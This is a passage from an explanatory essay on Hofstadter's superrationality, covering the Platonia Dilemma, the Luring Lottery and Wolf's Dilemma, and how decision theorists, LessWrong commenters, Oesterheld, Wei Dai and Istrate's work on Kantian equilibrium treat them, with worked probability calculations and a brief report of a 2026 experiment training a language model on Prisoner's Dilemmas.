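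## What have decision theorists made of the two games?

Much of the later interest in superrationality came from LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others asked how an agent should decide when other agents reason as it does. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies or predictions of the agent. If all twenty Platonia players followed this theory and knew that they all did, each would choose a die as if choosing for everyone.

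Hofstadter's essays were available only in print or as pirated scans until gwern posted a transcription on LessWrong, *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012). In the preface, gwern credits superrationality with partly inspiring timeless and updateless decision theory. In the highest-rated comment, Alex Flint called the first essay by far the best introduction to this kind of reasoning, and singled out Hofstadter's remark that schoolchildren don't choose the answer to a division problem but figure it out. If a decision is also the result of a process, a player can ask whether a similar process is running in somebody else.

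According to LessWrong's page on superrationality, Hofstadter coined "superrational" rather than argue over the meaning of "rational", while Yudkowsky tried to reclaim "rational" for much the same intuition. As a result, members of the site don't use "superrational" consistently.

Decision theorists have written little about the Platonia Dilemma or the Luring Lottery. The comments under gwern's post are mostly about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 2013 raffle used the lottery's shrinking prize, but its players didn't need dice. Most objections to superrationality also concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some work differently in the other two games.

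### Did Hofstadter redefine "rational"?

One LessWrong commenter accused Hofstadter of changing the meaning of "rational" to win the argument. In this account, he first takes it to mean that rational players reach the same answer, which rules out one cooperating while the other defects. Then he takes it to mean that they don't pass up money, which rules out mutual defection. But if the second meaning applied from the start, neither player would cooperate, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so only mutual defection would be left.

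Others had suggested that Hofstadter meant players who know that they share a method of deciding, or who are at least both smart and know what being smart involves. They agreed that "smart" was too vague to support a proof, and one of them saw timeless decision theory as an attempt to make the idea more rigorous. The commenter replied that two players who are both known to be rational would still defect.

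The accusation is partly fair. Hofstadter doesn't contradict himself, since he compares only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike and picks the better one. But he and the defectors disagree about whether a rational player should ignore the other outcomes, and a definition can't settle that. He also disputed the meaning of the old word "rational" more than LessWrong's page suggests. In September, he discussed the biologist Garrett Hardin's view that individual and group rationality are bound to conflict. He answered that people who understand their shared situation and still act as if they were alone are "acting totally irrationally".

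The commenter also proposed that we shouldn't call a game a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players can't choose differently from one another. Superrational players in the Platonia Dilemma can choose differently, because they all use the same randomized strategy but each roll of the die can lead to a different action.

The dominance argument is also weaker in the Platonia Dilemma, where sending a telegram is only weakly dominant. A player who is sure that somebody else will send a telegram loses nothing by rolling a die to decide whether to send one.

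### Wolf's Dilemma

Bob Wolf, the logician who had called the Prisoner's Dilemma a paradox, also had little faith in the other players. When Hofstadter pressed him, he invented a game that Hofstadter named Wolf's Dilemma. Twenty people from your high school graduation class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, everyone who didn't push gets nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push. Wolf said he would push without hesitation, even if the other players were all logicians.

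In Wolf's Dilemma, superrationality and Nash equilibrium don't conflict. If the other nineteen hold back, pushing costs you $900, so the only reason to push is fear that somebody else will. As Hofstadter put it, people defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they hope the other player will choose differently, and push in Wolf's Dilemma because they fear that another player will.

Hofstadter called the way this fear can grow "reverberant doubt". You start out certain that everyone should hold back. Then it occurs to you that one of the twenty might waver, which makes you waver a little too. But if you are wavering, the others probably are as well, and twenty people wavering is much more dangerous than one. They can all see this, so it seems likely that somebody will push, and you decide to push. He suspected that "amiable slowpokes" might do better than logicians, who would get to the end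 of this argument faster.

The slide is less inevitable than he makes it sound. If the others decide independently, holding back is worth more than $100 on average until each of them is about 11% likely to push. When each has a 1% chance of pushing, holding back is still worth about $826, so a player who notices that much doubt and works out the best response should hold back. Doubt should lead to pushing only if it is large to begin with, or if the players expect one another to panic instead of doing this calculation.

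Doubt about the other players has a different effect in the Platonia Dilemma, where it lowers your chance of winning. Suppose each of the other nineteen has a 10% chance of being someone who always sends a telegram, and otherwise rolls the twenty-sided die. The chance that they all abstain is (0.9 × 0.95)¹⁹, so if you send a telegram, the chance that it is the only one falls from 37.7% to about 5%. If you roll, your chance of winning falls from 1.9% to about 0.25%.

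These doubts make the game less valuable, but they don't change the best die. The possible habitual senders multiply a roller's chance of winning by 0.9¹⁹ whatever die the rollers use, so twenty sides are still best. If each of the other players instead had a 10% chance of being someone who never sends, the rollers should switch to eighteen sides.

The Luring Lottery is far more fragile. If each of 9,999 other readers had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a million, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 22,000.

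### How alike do the players have to be?

In a comment on gwern's post, orthonormal suggested a way to account for players who don't reason superrationally. You estimate how many players do, treat your decision as determining theirs too, and treat everyone else's as fixed. In Hofstadter's game with his twenty friends, a group of eight superrational players would gain by cooperating even if the other twelve all defected, since each of the eight would get $21 instead of $19. If everyone outside the group cooperated, the group would need at least eleven members to gain by cooperating, because defecting against cooperators pays so well. By this method, orthonormal would have defected in 1983, when none of the friends seemed to be reasoning superrationally, but might have cooperated with experienced LessWrong members.

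Caspar Oesterheld replied that it should be the other way round. People who come up with the argument themselves and know nothing about how others handle such problems have only their own decision to go on, so it is strong evidence of what everyone else will decide. LessWrong members may already have read surveys and experiments on the subject, so their own decision adds little evidence.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses a simplified version of Hofstadter's game. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. Oesterheld distinguishes between telling the players that they are all highly rational and telling them that they think alike about strange problems. Hofstadter's game was closer to the first version, in which players still have to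 infer from their shared rationality that they will decide alike, and many of his friends didn't make that inference.

Cooperation can pay even if the players aren't copies of one another. You give up $5 by answering C, but cooperation from all nineteen others is worth $38 to you. So C is the better answer if choosing it over D makes you think each of the others is at least 14 percentage points more likely to answer C.

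The Platonia Dilemma is more demanding. Suppose the others are sure to roll if you do. Sending without rolling would make you twenty times as likely to win if they still rolled, so you should roll unless your decision to skip the roll leaves at most a 95% chance that somebody else skips it too. If the others each skip independently, a 15% chance that each does so is enough to justify rolling. But if they would either all copy you or all roll regardless, you have to be more than 95% sure that they would copy you. In the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, only the average number of cooperators matters, so these two kinds of resemblance would be equally good.

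Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few practical implications for people on Earth, because we usually have other evidence about how people behave. He instead applies the idea to beings in distant parts of a very large universe, whose behaviour we can't observe. Readers of *Scientific American* did have such evidence. However carefully they reasoned, they knew enough about strangers and contests to expect some entrants to submit large numbers.

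Unlike magazine readers, copies of a language model reason the same way. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, scored each one by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced those that scored above average. This comparison holds the other players' behaviour fixed, as the test for a Nash equilibrium does, so the training favoured defection even though the researchers had told the model that it was playing a copy. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of choice. Causal decision theorists consider only what an action causes, and therefore recommend defecting. The researchers tested neither the Platonia Dilemma nor the Luring Lottery.

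### When the players need to differ

Thinking alike can also be a handicap. The two copies who both picked heads because it comes first alphabetically were playing a game that rewards matching. In a companion game, they win only if they choose differently. Alphabetical order can't help them there, because any rule that leads one copy to heads leads the other to heads too. The best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives them a 50% chance of winning. If their coins always landed the same way, they could never win.

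Yet the second game is the first with the names "heads" and "tails" swapped for one player. Game theorists normally assume that renaming the options makes no difference, but for superrational copies it reduces the chance of success from 100% to 50%. A commenter familiar with distributed computing thought this unsurprising, since getting identical processors to agree and getting them to take different roles are separate problems. Getting them to take different roles is harder, but processors can do it by generating random numbers and comparing them. Players in the Platonia Dilemma can generate random numbers too, but trying to compare them would cancel the offer.

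Another commenter pointed out that players who know they are number 1 and number 2 can use the numbers to choose differently. The same trick would work for Platonia if the letters were numbered from 1 to 20 and everyone knew this. The players could all conclude that number 1 should send a telegram and the others shouldn't. Somebody would be certain to win, and before seeing the numbers each player would have a 5% chance, compared with 1.9% using dice.

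Nineteen players would then open their letters and find that they had lost. If they were sure that number 1 would send a telegram, they would have nothing to gain by sending a second, which would destroy the prize. But if they suspected that number 1 might forget, they would lose nothing by sending one and might win a billion dollars.

Numbering the players in the Luring Lottery would raise the expected payoff, but players would still be tempted to enter. If only player 1 of 10,000 entered, and only once, each player's expected payoff before the numbers were assigned would be $100, compared with about $52 if they used dice to decide whether to enter. But any other player could also submit one entry and have an even chance of winning $500,000.

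Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, found that its original version couldn't always make use of such numbers. In his example, an agent and its copy, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. In the original version, an agent takes its input, works out the expected utility of each possible output and returns the best one (McAllister 2011, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*). So copy 1 has to consider what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry the copies always match, and both options are worth nothing. If copy 2 would choose B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

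In Dai's revised version, the agent chooses a complete plan before taking its number into account. McAllister writes a plan as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, with expected utility

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *U*(*E*) is the value of a possible course of events *E*, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows *f*. The agent follows the plan that scores highest. Dai's example has four possible plans. Two of them win, and the copies break the tie in the same way, so they choose differently and collect the money. With twenty numbered players, there are 1,048,576 plans for who sends a telegram, and exactly twenty of them produce a winner.

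Dai's copies want the same thing, because either both get $10 or neither does. Platonia's players each want the billion for themselves, so a player who looked at their number first would prefer the plan in which the player with that number sends the telegram. The players have to choose a plan as if they hadn't seen their numbers, just as they have to judge the plan of rolling a die before they roll it. Dai doubted that reasoning about correlations would be enough to give a good and fair result when agents have different preferences.

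### Kantian equilibrium

Some economists have reached Hofstadter's solution through moral philosophy. John Roemer suggested that people often choose the action that would be best if everyone took it, loosely following Kant's categorical imperative. Istrate notes that superrationality and Roemer's approach lead to the same mathematical definition, which is why Kantian equilibria are also called Hofstadter equilibria. Hofstadter's justification requires arguing that the other players' answers will match, whereas a Kantian agent judges an action by what would result if everyone took it, whatever the others will actually do.

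The philosopher Jon Elster has criticized Kantian optimization as a form of magical thinking. Istrate doesn't defend it as rational, but points to experiments in which people often judged whether an action was moral by imagining that everybody did it. On this view, it is useful to know what such people will do even if they are mistaken.

Istrate classifies the Platonia Dilemma as a market entry game, a type that Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth studied. In these games, people decide whether to enter a market that becomes less attractive as more of them enter. The Luring Lottery fits this description too. Istrate uses the Platonia Dilemma to show why Kantian agents sometimes need mixed strategies.

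Istrate showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player symmetric game has a shared mixed strategy with at least a given payoff. The problem is easy in symmetric coordination games, where players get nothing unless they all choose the same action, because they can pick the action with the highest payoff. In harder games, players who relied on different approximations could end up with different strategies, even if they all accepted Hofstadter's argument.

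They can also go wrong when several answers are equally good. In one of Istrate's examples, two players get 5 each if they both choose C or both choose E. If one chooses C and the other E, they get 1 and 2, which is worse for both than any other kind of outcome. Istrate proves that when *k* players choose at random among *r* equally good actions, they can do up to *r*ᵏ⁻¹ times worse than if they all chose the same one. For twenty players and two such actions, that is a factor of 524,288. The theorem covers only games in which choosing alike is best, so it does not apply to the Platonia Dilemma.

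Istrate concludes that a general definition of Kantian equilibrium should allow players to randomize together. In another example, two players get 100 and 200 if they choose differently, but 10 each or 6 each if they choose alike. If they randomize separately, the best shared strategy gives each of them about 79 on average. If they used a coin toss they both saw to settle who gets the 200, each could expect 150. Platonia's players would benefit from a shared draw for the same reason, but the letter doesn't provide one, and they can't arrange it without contacting each other.
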